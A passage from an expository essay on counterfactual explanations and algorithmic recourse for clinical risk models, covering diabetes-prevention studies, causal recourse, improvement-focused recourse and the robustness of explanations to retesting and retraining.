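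Nagesh and colleagues instead trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records and rebuilds them, to turn a patient's record directly into an altered one. The training favors records that stay close to the original, reach the other class and change few measurements. For the same patient, the network altered only the systolic pressure, which fell from 100 to 70 over the 48 hours. Three physicians then judged whether each record was both plausible and relevant, without knowing which method had produced it. They accepted 73% of the new method's vasopressor records and 23% of DiCE's. For ventilators, the figures were 60% and 40%. The sample was small, with ten records per method for each treatment. The gain in realism also had a drawback, since 10 to 15% of the new method's records failed to change the prediction, while all of DiCE's changed it.

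The relevance criterion can conflict with faithfulness. If a ventilator model had learned to rely on bilirubin, a faithful explanation would have to mention bilirubin, and a search that steered away from it would hide the fault from the physician. The physicians' ratings could not reveal this, because they judged whether the altered patient made medical sense. Keeping the altered record close to real patients works only if the training data contain enough people like this one. For a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, the filter would tend to pull the record towards more typical patients.

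Realism also conflicts with sparsity. The most realistic altered record is an actual patient's record from the other class. When Le and colleagues used the nearest such patient as the explanation on the Pima diabetes data, she differed from the original woman in an average of 6.9 of the eight features. Their own program changed fewer than two. But because it could change at most five features, only about 80% of the altered records reached the other class, on average across their eleven datasets.

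Clinicians notice that there are many altered patients to choose from. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed eleven clinicians in the Netherlands. One objected that a counterfactual explanation turns attention from the current patient to a different one, and asked why anyone should look at this particular one when there are endless others. Röber and colleagues link the question to the choice of distance measure, and add that closeness in real situations may differ from mathematical closeness. A developer who filters out impossible changes can answer that this altered patient was the nearest among those whose changes somebody judged possible. That is a better answer than "it was the nearest", though the clinician may then reasonably ask who made the judgement.

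### A test on diabetes prevention

The most complete medical example is *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, by Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022). They used Canadian general practice records of 2,791 patients who were later diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who were not. For the first group, they averaged each measurement over the period from six years to one year before diagnosis, so the records describe people who did not yet have the disease. The ten features were age, sex, diagnosed high blood pressure, fasting glucose, BMI, systolic blood pressure, triglycerides (a blood fat), and total, LDL and HDL cholesterol.

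Lenatti and colleagues' classifier fits one closed region around the high-risk group and another around the low-risk group. Each region encloses as many of the group's members as possible in as little space as possible, and people who fall in neither are left unclassified. To find the low-risk case nearest a patient, the program generates 10,000 points in the low-risk region and picks the closest one that lies outside the high-risk region. Age and sex stay fixed. A patient who has hypertension keeps it in the altered record, because the condition is chronic and the database has no end date for it. However, the program would allow a patient without hypertension to acquire it in moving to low risk, which Lenatti and colleagues admit is counterintuitive.

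The first version of the low-risk region was too large. It contained 36% of the test patients who went on to develop diabetes, while the high-risk region contained 41% and the rest fell in neither. Nearest cases also sat at the edge of the low-risk region, where a small fluctuation in a patient's measurements would put her back at high risk. Lenatti and colleagues therefore shrank the region until it contained fewer than 8% of the future diabetic patients in the training data (9% in the test data). This made the recommendations more demanding. For one woman with a glucose of 6.2 mmol/L and a systolic pressure of 133, the targets fell from 5.3 and 124 to 4.5 and 114. The stricter version also found a nearest case for a smaller share of patients, 882 of 1,361 compared with 731 of 734 for the first version.

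These are the median changes under the stricter version:

| Group | Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | BMI | HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hypertension | −1.25 | −4.9 | −5.3 | +0.41 |
| Women without hypertension | −0.50 | −1.2 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Men with hypertension | −1.31 | −7.5 | −2.2 | +0.68 |
| Men without hypertension | −0.80 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +0.76 |

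On average, the changes go in the direction a doctor would expect, since doctors like to see higher HDL cholesterol. But the median BMI change among women without hypertension is +0.05, so about half of them would have to gain weight to match their nearest low-risk case, and more than a quarter would need a higher fasting glucose. The filters stop the program from changing a patient's age but not from recommending a change in the wrong direction. Allowing glucose and BMI only to decrease would prevent this, but it would probably leave even more patients without a nearest case.

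Lenatti and colleagues then asked seven clinicians, including two in primary care and one endocrinologist, to judge some of the results. All seven agreed with the targets for the woman in the example above, a 63-year-old with hypertension. Her targets included lowering her BMI from 28.7 to 25, but also lowering her HDL from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, even though the optimal level for women is above 1.3. The clinicians may have overlooked this or thought it unimportant, as the question concerned diabetes and only two of the seven named HDL as relevant to their judgements.

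The seven clinicians split over a 55-year-old man with hypertension and a BMI of 44.1, whose targets were a BMI of 40, a glucose of 5.0 instead of 5.8, and a systolic pressure of 134 instead of 157. Three moderately disagreed, two moderately agreed and two strongly agreed. The main complaint was that the fall in BMI was too small to reduce his risk of diabetes. Lenatti and colleagues reply that it is a 9% reduction, and that they were looking for the smallest change that could work in a fairly short time. But the program had looked for the smallest change that satisfied the classifier, while the clinicians were judging what would be enough for the patient. The clinicians could also be wrong about risk. Four of the seven rated an 84-year-old woman with a glucose of 6.0 as at minor risk, and she developed diabetes within a year.

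The clinicians also pointed out that the same targets do not suit everyone. Some patients cannot exercise because of restricted mobility, and some cannot change their diet. Metformin, a drug that lowers glucose, is unsuitable for people with liver or kidney disease or heart failure. The ten features record none of these limitations, so no filter on those features could account for them.

### From a changed value to something a patient can do

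After the filters remove age and rule out a BMI of 18, the invented patient still has her original explanation, that a glucose of 5.5 would put her in the low-risk class. But glucose is a measurement that nobody can change directly. She might eat differently, exercise, lose weight or take metformin, and the explanation doesn't show which of these, if any, would bring her glucose to 5.5.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this gap between features and actions is general. They consider an applicant whom a lender would accept if either her income or her time in her current job were greater. A better-paid job raises her income but resets her time in the job, so she may still be refused. If she waits for a raise, both features improve, and she needs a smaller raise than the explanation implies.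 The explanation changes only her income, but both actions also change her time in the job. Wachter and colleagues had seen part of this problem when they suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the altered case would be realistic.

Time causes the same problem in a clinic. Suppose the invented patient takes two years to lower her glucose to 5.5, and her BMI stays the same. She is then 62, her score is 0.01, and the model still classes her as high-risk. The original explanation was true of the model on the day she received it, but it treated her age as fixed. Weight loss is a further complication because it may lower her glucose as well as her BMI.

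Barocas and colleagues also count gaming, or changing a feature without taking the steps the decision-maker had in mind, as a case of the same gap. A patient who ate carefully only in the days before her blood test might get a lower reading and a different prediction without reducing her risk much. They also dispute that the spread of values in the training data can put different features on a common scale. In the worked example, 4 points of BMI count as the same distance as 0.5 mmol/L of glucose because each is one median absolute deviation. This equivalence reflects how people in the reference group differ from one another, and it doesn't show how hard either change would be for her.

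An earlier paper had already dealt with part of the problem. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that she can act on. Their program works with an action a, a list of amounts to add to the person's features x, and solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = the desired class and a ∈ A(x)

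Here A(x) is the set of actions feasible for this person, and none of them changes a fixed feature. Other features can have their own limits and step sizes, and users can add rules, such as allowing at most one of a group of features to change. The cost function can also reflect how hard each change is, rather than use a general-purpose distance. The result is a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. For the invented patient, it might contain a glucose of 5.5 with no change in BMI, a glucose of 5.6 with a BMI of 29, and a glucose of 5.7 with a BMI of 28. The two combined options may be easier to reach, depending on the patient, and the plain nearest-case search would not have returned them.

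The program of Ustun and colleagues either finds the smallest feasible change that would alter the prediction or proves that there is none. In their credit-scoring experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The search of Wachter and colleagues can't prove this. If it returns "be 43 years younger", a feasible change might still exist. The program works only for linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums like the invented patient's, and not for neural networks.

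This is a good answer to the complaint that explanations recommend impossible changes, but only a partial answer to Barocas and colleagues, who knew of such work. An action in this method is still a change in feature values, and the program contains no information about what a person would do to produce it. Barocas and colleagues argue that excluding every impossible change in advance would require knowing which real actions change which features, which is not always obvious. They also see this as a kind of paternalism, because whoever sets the limits and costs decides for the person what is reasonable, and can only do it well by learning more about her life. That objection has less force in a clinic than at a bank, since a doctor often already knows about a patient's kidneys or bad knee and can ask her about the rest.

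The proof that no feasible action exists also depends on the limits. Suppose a clinic using the invented model lets BMI fall no lower than 25 and glucose no lower than 5.5. An 82-year-old woman who reached both limits would have a score of 0.01, so the program would certify that she cannot reach the low-risk class. If the glucose limit were 5.4, she could. Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose limits to avoid wrongly concluding that a person has no feasible action. They accept that some people will then receive drastic recommendations, which an audit can detect by their high cost-function values. With strict limits, an older patient may hear that nothing she does will change the prediction. That can be true of the model even when weight loss or better glucose control would still benefit her.

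## Checking whether the change would alter the illness or only the prediction

The statement "If your BMI were 18, the model would put you in the low-risk class" is true of the invented patient's model, but the calculation behind it lowers her BMI and leaves her glucose at 6.4 mmol/L. Wachter and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a counterfactual explanation, in which some variables take new values "and all other variables had remained constant". A program can meet the condition by editing one number in a record, but if the patient actually lost 13 points of BMI, her glucose would probably fall too.

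Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the nearest case works as a plan of action only if the features a patient changes don't affect her other features, or if she also acts to hold those other features fixed. Measurements of a single body usually do affect one another, and holding them fixed can be absurd. Suppose each point of BMI lost lowers glucose by 0.1 mmol/L. If the patient lost 13 points, her glucose would fall from 6.4 to 5.1, and she would have to raise it back to 6.4 to match the explanation.

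### Working out what an action does

Calculating what would follow from weight loss takes a causal model. Researchers usually draw one as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and attach an equation to each variable. For the invented patient, the graph has an arrow from BMI to glucose, and the equation, which is also invented, is

glucose := 3.0 + 0.1 × BMI + u

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, so changing BMI changes glucose, but not the reverse. The term u stands for everything else that affects glucose, such as diet, genes and medicines, and differs from person to person.

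An intervention sets a variable by acting on it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(BMI = 25.8) means that somebody brings the BMI to 25.8, whatever it would otherwise have been. The effects then follow the arrows from causes to effects and never run backwards. Pearl's method for working out what an intervention would do to one particular person has three steps:

- Abduction: infer the person's unobserved terms from her record. With u at zero, the equation gives a glucose of 6.1 for a BMI of 31. The patient's glucose is 6.4, so her u is 0.3.
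- Action: put the intervention into the model. Here, BMI becomes 25.8.
- Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on the changed variable, keeping the person's own u. Her glucose becomes 3.0 + 2.58 + 0.3 = 5.88.

With these values her score is 0.3 − 0.12 − 0.18 = 0, the point at which the model stops classing her as high-risk. Each point of BMI she loses lowers her score by 0.10 directly and by another 0.15 through glucose, so she needs to lose 5.2 points, about a sixth of her weight, rather than 13.

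The abduction step assumes that u stays the same after the action. That is reasonable if the patient's extra 0.3 comes from her genes, but not if it comes from a cold she had on the day of the test. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the assumption clearly fails. A patient in a closed psychiatric facility applies to spend a day outside, and a model predicts the patient's risk of self-harm that day from a general risk score and a quick examination of mood. The weather and the choice of questions also affect the result, and both vary from day to day, so inferring them from yesterday's record would reveal nothing about their values today.

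### Causal recourse

Karimi and colleagues build the three steps into a search, which researchers call causal recourse. Instead of looking for the nearest altered record, the program looks for the cheapest action a, given the person's record x:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(the record after do(a)) = the desired class

The size of a change now counts only what the person acts on, not the effects that follow from it. This can alter which change is smallest. Lowering the patient's glucose directly takes a change of 1.7 median absolute deviations, the unit of distance used in the worked example. Lowering her BMI took a change of 3.25 when glucose stayed fixed, but it takes only 1.3 when glucose falls with it. The program would now recommend weight loss, whereas the nearest-case search picked lower glucose.

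The same thing happens in their loan example. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. The nearest approved cases have a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, raising it to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, which is enough for approval. On German credit records, the nearest-case recommendation for one 32-year-old man was, in effect, to apply again six years later. The causal recommendation was to wait a year and ask for $800 less. Over 50 applicants, the nearest-case actions took on average 39% more effort with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. But the researchers assumed the causal graph and fitted its equations to the data, so these figures hold only if the graph is right.

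Ignoring causes can also make an action look more effective than it is. If a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill to improve the predicted yield, the paddy will also be colder, so the prediction may not change.

Actionability filters work better if they separate the features a patient can act on directly from those that change as a result. The patient can't act directly on her glucose, but it would fall if she lost weight. A filter that froze every feature she can't act on would hold her glucose at 6.4 and hide most of the benefit of losing weight. Karimi and colleagues also point out that some actions add to a process without replacing it. When a doctor gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, the insulin level in her blood rises but her body continues to regulate it, so the model has to treat the dose as an addition rather than a new fixed level.

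Each BMI point has a weight of 0.10 because that weight improved the predictive model's predictions, and the causal model covers only how BMI affects glucose. Neither shows how losing 5.2 BMI points would change the patient's chance of developing diabetes.

### Lowering a marker without treating the illness

Suppose a blood marker is high in 90% of people who have an illness and 20% of people who don't. In a clinic with 100 ill and 100 well patients, 110 have a high marker, and 90 of them are ill, a probability of 0.82. Of the 90 with a normal marker, 10 are ill, a probability of 0.11. A classifier trained on these records would give a patient with a high marker a 0.82 probability of illness, and a faithful counterfactual explanation would be "if your marker were normal, the model would give you a probability of 0.11".

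Now suppose that the illness raises the marker, and that a drug lowers the marker without treating the illness. If the patient takes the drug and her marker becomes normal, her probability of illness is still 0.82, because the drug has changed only an effect of the illness. The classifier receives just the new reading, so it returns 0.11. That is the probability for people whose marker is normal without the drug, most of whom are well.

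The clinic's records could have arisen in other ways, and the answer depends on which is right:

| How the marker and the illness are related | Probability of illness after the drug |
|---|---|
| The illness raises the marker | 0.82 |
| A third factor causes both | 0.82 |
| The marker causes the illness | 0.11 |

Each of these could produce exactly the same 200 records, and therefore the same classifier and explanation. More patients of the same kind would not help to tell these possibilities apart.

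In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call a response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the condition behind it, and improvement if it changes the condition. Their example is a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Contributing more is improvement if it builds skill, but gaming if skill only leads people to contribute. They prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

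They add that a classifier that relies entirely on effects can still encourage improvement, as long as the easiest way to change the effect is to act on its cause. If drugs could lower the marker only by treating the illness, a patient who lowered her marker with a drug would have got better. So a clinic needs to know what causes a value, what the value causes, and how a patient could realistically change it.

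### Cough drops and vaccination

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, apply the same idea to a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model classes them as uninfected. In their deliberately simple simulation, half the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of those are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the others. Symptoms appear in 95% of infected visitors and 5% of uninfected ones. A model trained on 2,000 simulated visitors admits everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not.

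When the model turns a visitor away, causal recourse recommends removing the symptoms, for instance with cough drops, because this is assigned less effort (0.1) than vaccination (0.5). The model then admits the visitor, whose infection status has not changed. About 95% of the visitors who follow this advice have Covid, so the model's accuracy for them falls from about 95% to about 5%.

Causal recourse goes wrong here even though its causal model is correct. The model links vaccination to symptoms but doesn't contain infection as a variable of its own, so the search can only aim at the prediction. König and colleagues add the condition to the causal model and change the target of the search. The approaches compare as follows:

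| Method | What the program looks for | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The nearest altered record | The model puts the altered record in the desired class |
| Causal recourse | The cheapest action | After the action, the model is likely enough to give the desired class |
| Improvement-focused recourse | The cheapest action | After the action, the person is likely enough to be in the desired condition |

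Improvement-focused recourse requires P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ, where Y = 1 means that the person is actually in the desired condition and γ is a chosen confidence level, such as 0.95. Causal recourse uses the model's prediction in place of Y. Only acting on a cause of the condition can change it, so improvement-focused recourse never recommends treating a symptom. In the hospital example, it recommends vaccination. The simulation leaves out time, so this recommendation is best read as a way to lower the visitor's risk before a later visit, not to cure her during this one.

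König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. One is a more detailed Covid simulation, loosely modelled on a real screening calculator, with features such as vaccinations, population density, fever and fatigue. In another, every feature is a cause of the condition. With the required confidence set at 95%, the results for these two were:

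| Simulation | Method | Prediction changed | Condition changed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid screening | Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused recourse | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| Every feature a cause | Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 41% | 3.08 |
| Every feature a cause | Causal recourse | 100% | 49% | 2.44 |
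| Every feature a cause | Improvement-focused recourse | 100% | 95% | 4.08 |

In the Covid simulation, the two methods that aim to change the prediction did so for everyone but improved nobody's condition. The other simulation's result is more surprising, because there was no symptom to treat and still only about half of the people improved. This happened because these methods look for the smallest change that brings the model's probability to the threshold of 0.5, and at that probability about half of such people will be in the desired condition.

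This applies to the invented patient too. At a BMI of 25.8, her probability is exactly 0.5. Even if the model's probability were her actual chance of developing diabetes and its weights were true causal effects, half of the women who did what the explanation suggests would still develop the disease. To bring her chance down to 25%, she would have to lose nearly a third of her weight, reaching a BMI of 21.4, with glucose at 5.44.

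The 95% result confirms that improvement-focused recourse works as intended when the causal model is correct. The researchers wrote the simulations and could give every method the correct model, so the result does not show how well improvement-focused recourse would work in a hospital.

König and colleagues argue against requiring an action to change both the condition and the prediction. If an action would really help someone, they think it is wrong to withhold it because a particular model's prediction would not reflect the benefit. They prefer to make sure that the model stays accurate after people have acted, and they show that improvement then usually changes the prediction too. With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of the new class. Treating symptoms has no such guarantee, and it may no longer change even the prediction once the hospital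 refits the model.

Their argument is stronger for a patient than for a loan applicant, who may not care why the bank changed its mind. They allow that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. That exception might cover a patient who is denied a referral she needs because of a badly designed score, though she would still be ill after getting the referral.

### Patterns that real records contain

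The best-known medical case comes from a 1990s project, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned from the records that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A counterfactual explanation such as "without your asthma, you would be in the high-risk class" would have described the model accurately. But a hospital that acted on the model would have sent patients with asthma home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients, because it might have learned this pattern and others like it that nobody would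 spot.

Asthma did lead to better survival in those hospitals, because patients with asthma received intensive care. This differs somewhat from the usual kind of confounding, in which a third factor causes both the apparent cause and the outcome. The records became misleading when somebody proposed to change who received that care. A causal model that included treatment would have shown the problem, whereas an explanation of the prediction could only have reproduced the pattern in the records.

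A stranger example comes from mental health records in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, England. Researchers trained models to predict death among 1,706 patients with schizophrenia, using age, diagnoses, medicines and social circumstances. Their machine learning model predicted death fairly well. Given one patient who died and one who did not, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. To explain a prediction, the researchers switched yes-or-no features on and off in the patient's record, alone or in groups, and noted how the predicted probability of death changed. One explanation was that a patient's probability of death was low "because the patient has self-harmed before" and had at some point taken antipsychotic drugs. Eleven other patients had the same characteristics.

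It is implausible that self-harm protects people. The researchers had already found a similar pattern in a simpler model, where second-generation antipsychotics and a past suicide attempt were associated with lower mortality. When they removed the 539 surviving patients who had both characteristics and retrained the model on the remaining 1,167, a past attempt no longer appeared protective. They suggested that these patients might have received very good care after the attempt, and proposed testing this in another group of patients.

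Removing the 539 shows which patients produced the pattern, but not why they survived. Once these survivors were gone, every remaining patient with both characteristics had died, so the apparent protection was almost bound to disappear, whatever had caused it. Good care could have produced the original pattern, but so could differences in how long patients lived during the study. The features recorded whether something had happened at any point during the study, and the outcome was whether the patient died during it. A patient who lives through years of follow-up has more time to receive a new prescription or have an episode of self-harm recorded than one who dies in the first few months. Long survival could therefore produce the features. Epidemiologists call a related mistake immortal time bias. These two possible causes would call for different responses from a mental health service, and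 the class-contrastive explanation is equally compatible with both.

### Diagnosis as a question about causes

The examples so far start from a prediction and show what would change it. Jonathan Richens and colleagues argued in 2020 that diagnosis should start from the disease. Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by how probable they are given the patient's symptoms. In an example Richens and colleagues give, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue, and a good doctor would suggest angina. A program may rate emphysema, a lung disease, as probable because it is common among elderly smokers, even though it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms.

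Their program uses a network that links risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. One of its rankings scores each disease by the number of the patient's symptoms expected to disappear if a doctor could cure that disease and nothing else. Another scores it by the number expected to remain if every other possible cause were absent. For both, the program infers the unobserved factors from the patient's symptoms (abduction), sets the disease or the other causes to "absent" (action) and works out which symptoms would follow (prediction).

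A counterfactual explanation of a classifier works in the opposite direction, altering the symptoms and recalculating the disease label. Lowering the marker would not cure the illness, though curing the illness would usually lower the marker. An answer to "why angina rather than emphysema?" therefore explains the patient's symptoms if it cites what curing angina would do, and explains the program if it cites which symptoms would switch the label.

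Richens and colleagues tested the idea on 1,671 written cases, which they also gave to 44 doctors. The doctors averaged 71.4% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for ranking diseases by probability and 77.3% for the causal ranking. Both rankings used the same network, so the improvement came from the ranking method and not from extra medical knowledge. However, written cases are tidier than real patients, and the method needs a causal network of diseases and symptoms, which most classifiers that assign a risk class don't have.

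### Whether to insist on a causal model

Wachter and colleagues did not use causal models, arguing that they are hard to build and explain and may be irrelevant. That argument is sound for some purposes.

The clearest case is checking a record for mistakes. Suppose the laboratory measured the invented patient's glucose at 5.4 and somebody typed 6.4. Correcting the entry brings her score to −0.2, which is low-risk. Everything else, including her BMI, stays the same, because a typing error doesn't affect her body. Wachter and colleagues likewise treat errors in different variables as independent.

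Explanations that change only the prediction are also defensible when the question is what the model relies on. König and colleagues imagine someone who cannot get into an event because a model gives her a high Covid risk, based on a spurious link with her country of origin. Advice to get vaccinated might help her get in, but to object she needs to know that the model used her country of origin. She would learn this from the explanation "If your country of origin were different, your predicted risk would have been lower." An explanation faithful to the model has to include features that have no effect on the illness, because those are often the ones worth contesting.

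The defence fails when the explanation is used as advice. Wachter and colleagues wanted their explanations to help people change future decisions, which depends on causes whether or not anyone models them. Karimi and colleagues reply that a person who acts on the nearest case is already relying on a very crude causal model, in which no feature affects any other or features can be held fixed without effort. They suggest calling such explanations contrastive instead of counterfactual, to avoid overstating what the method provides. The difficulty of building a good causal model is therefore a reason to limit what the explanation is used for, not to use the crude model by default.

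### When nobody is sure of the causal model

Karimi and colleagues concede that people rarely know the true causal model of what they want to change. König and colleagues agree, but add that it is impossible to guide action without causal knowledge. How well a clinic can tell whether a change would alter the illness or only the prediction depends on how much of the causal model it has.

Someone who knows the graph but not the equations can still estimate an action's average effect among people who match the patient on every feature the action cannot affect. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) introduced this version of causal recourse, and König and colleagues adapt it to improvement. For weight loss, the invented patient's group would be women of 60. Her glucose cannot be used to define the group because it depends on her BMI. The method also assumes that no hidden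 factor causes two of the variables in the graph, which is hard to test.

Working with a group loses information about the individual. If u averages zero among women of 60, a typical member reaches the threshold at a BMI of 27.6. The model would still class the invented patient as high-risk at that BMI, because her glucose is 0.3 above what the equation gives. It would be 6.06, and her score would be 0.45. Only applying the full equations to her own record shows that she reaches the threshold at 25.8.

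The full equations can also give false precision. In a trial in the simple hospital simulation, 91% of vaccinated visitors would be free of Covid. For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the full equations put the chance that she would have been free of Covid, had she been vaccinated, at 99.5%. This figure is higher because of how the researchers wrote the equation for infection. In it, the hidden factor that leaves some unvaccinated people uninfected would infect them if they were vaccinated, so an infection in an unvaccinated person is a strong sign that vaccination would have worked for her. Another equation could give the same trial results but put her chance at 91%. No experiment could show which equation is right, because that would require observing the same person both vaccinated and unvaccinated.

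If the dispute is about the size of an effect, a clinic can run the calculation across the plausible range. For the invented patient, the uncertain number is how much each point of BMI lost lowers her glucose:

| Fall in glucose per BMI point lost (mmol/L) | BMI at which she reaches the threshold | Her glucose at that BMI (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 6.40 |
| 0.05 | 23.6 | 6.03 |
| 0.1 | 25.8 | 5.88 |
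| 0.2 | 27.8 | 5.75 |

Losing weight lowers her score in every row, so that claim about the prediction holds despite the uncertainty. A target BMI is too uncertain to state, because it varies by nearly ten points depending on a number that nobody has measured for her.

If the dispute is about the direction of an arrow in the causal graph, a range of estimates doesn't help. Lowering the marker either leaves the probability of illness at 0.82 or reduces it to 0.11, and no value in between is right for any patient. Settling the question takes a trial that randomly assigns the drug and counts cases of the illness rather than readings of the marker. Because random assignment makes the groups alike in everything else, the trial can show what the drug does even if nobody knows the causal graph.

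Trials are limited too because, as Shmueli and colleagues note, causal inference normally estimates an average effect over a group, while a counterfactual explanation concerns one record. A trial might show that women of about 60 with a BMI near 31 develop diabetes less often if they lower it by five points, but it could not confirm that 25.8 is the right figure for this woman.

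## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model and stays true

Testing whether an explanation is faithful takes only access to the model, whereas finding out whether a change would alter an illness can take a clinical trial. Faithfulness is easier to check for counterfactual explanations than for rankings of a model's most important features, because we can run the altered record through the model and see whether it gets the other class, while a ranking has no agreed right answer to compare it with. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 14-item checklist for explanations in clinical software, instead regard counterfactual explanations as harder than other kinds to check for correctness. They suggest that judging their clinical sense may be more appropriate, and that does need judging as well as faithfulness.

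### Running the altered record through the model

Most search programs pass this first test because they don't stop until the class has changed. Failures appear when a program searches something other than the model itself. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared eight methods on four datasets, including the Pima diabetes records. One method, ROAR-LIME, fits a simple linear model around each person and searches that instead of the real network. The real network gave the other class to 97.3% of the Pima records ROAR-LIME had altered, but to only 72.8% of those it had altered in a wine-quality dataset.

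Rounding can also make a true explanation false. For the invented patient, the model switches class at a glucose of 5.53 mmol/L (99.7 mg/dL). A program that rounds this to the nearest whole number in mg/dL would print "if your glucose were 100", but at 100 her score is still 0.03, just inside the high-risk class. So the test must use the numbers the patient will read.

### Measuring the patient again

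*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists four things an explanation may have to withstand: small differences in the input, a person who narrowly misses the target, a rival model and an updated model. A clinic will constantly see patients narrowly miss the target, because repeated measurements vary.

Suppose the invented patient lowers her usual fasting glucose to exactly 5.5 mmol/L. Single readings will still vary around that value. Assume that they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L, which is also an invented figure. The threshold is only 0.03 mmol/L above her target, so 46% of her readings will land above it and put her back in the high-risk class, even though she has done what the explanation described.

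This happens because the nearest case, by definition, lies almost on the threshold. To have a 90% chance of a low-risk result, she has to aim 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold, at 5.53 − 0.38 = 5.15. If the clinic averages two tests, the standard deviation falls to 0.21 and a target of 5.26 is enough.

Her present class is much more stable than the one she would have at 5.5. If her usual level is 6.4 and her readings scatter around it in the same way, a second test would put her in the low-risk class only about 0.2% of the time. "You are in the high-risk class" and "at 5.5 you would be in the low-risk class" are both true of the model, but a repeat test will usually give the same class in the first case and often a different one in the second.

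### Retrained models

Hospitals update their models, and a patient may need a year or more to act on an explanation. Suppose that the clinic retrains the invented model on newer records and that everyone's score rises by 0.3. The patient's threshold then falls from 5.53 to 5.33, and a glucose of 5.5 puts her in the high-risk class even if the reading is exact. Retest variation comes on top of this:

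| Her usual glucose | Chance of a high-risk result, present model | Chance of a high-risk result, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (nearest case) | 46% | 71% |
| 5.15 (90% target) | 10% | 27% |
| 4.9 (the margin that DiCE uses) | 2% | 7% |

The margin built into DiCE therefore works as insurance, although it asks for a fall in glucose of 1.5 mmol/L instead of 0.9.

Real models behave much like this. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five small neural networks on the Pima records and used each method to generate an altered record for every woman a network classed as diabetic. They then made 200 changed versions of each network. Some started from different random weights or were trained on a resampled, enlarged or reduced set of patients. Others were trained with a few wrong labels or different settings, had a different number of units, or had their weights changed slightly. The original network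 always classed the altered records from Wachter and colleagues' search as low-risk, but only 58.6% of the changed networks did.

The networks' predictions changed little. Retraining on a resampled set of patients, the most disruptive change, altered an average of 4.9% of predictions across the four datasets, and changing the weights slightly altered 0.95%. Explanations are far more fragile than the predictions they explain because most patients are some distance from the threshold, while the nearest cases used to explain their predictions are on it.

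Some methods build altered records that are more likely to survive changes to the model. BetaRCE trains 32 extra networks on resampled data and keeps searching until the altered record is likely to pass with most of them. RobX moves the altered record towards a real patient whose low-risk class is stable under small random changes. On the Pima records, the altered records from the sturdiest methods survived between 98% and 100% of the model changes, but they required alterations 2.5 to 5 times as large as those from the plain search. However, records from APΔS survived 83.5% of the model changes with smaller alterations than the plain search made.

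The guarantee from APΔS is also narrow. It certifies that an altered record will probably keep its class when the network's weights shift by a small amount. On a breast cancer dataset, its records kept their class under 94% of such shifts. When the same network was retrained from different random starting weights, 11% of the records kept their class. The certificate doesn't cover retraining, so this result doesn't contradict it. A hospital that buys a "robust" explanation tool should therefore check which model updates the tool is robust to, and whether they include the updates it plans to make.

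König and colleagues ran a similar test on their four simulated datasets by refitting each model on the same data to about the same accuracy. On three datasets, the refitted models accepted 60%, 67% and 76% of the altered records from counterfactual explanations. On the Covid screening data they accepted all of them, possibly because removing a symptom such as fever is an all-or-nothing change that moves a record well past the threshold. Those changes had no effect on anyone's infection, so surviving a refit is no evidence that an explanation helps the patient. Improvement-focused recourse, which aims to change the condition itself and requires more change, survived 98% to 99% of the refits on the other three datasets when its target confidence was 95%.

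### Equally accurate rivals

A retrained model replaces the old one, but a rival may be in use in the next hospital at the same time. Suppose that another team has trained an equally accurate model on similar patients, with the score

s = 0.03 × (age − 50) + 0.15 × (BMI − 27) + 1.0 × (glucose − 6.0)

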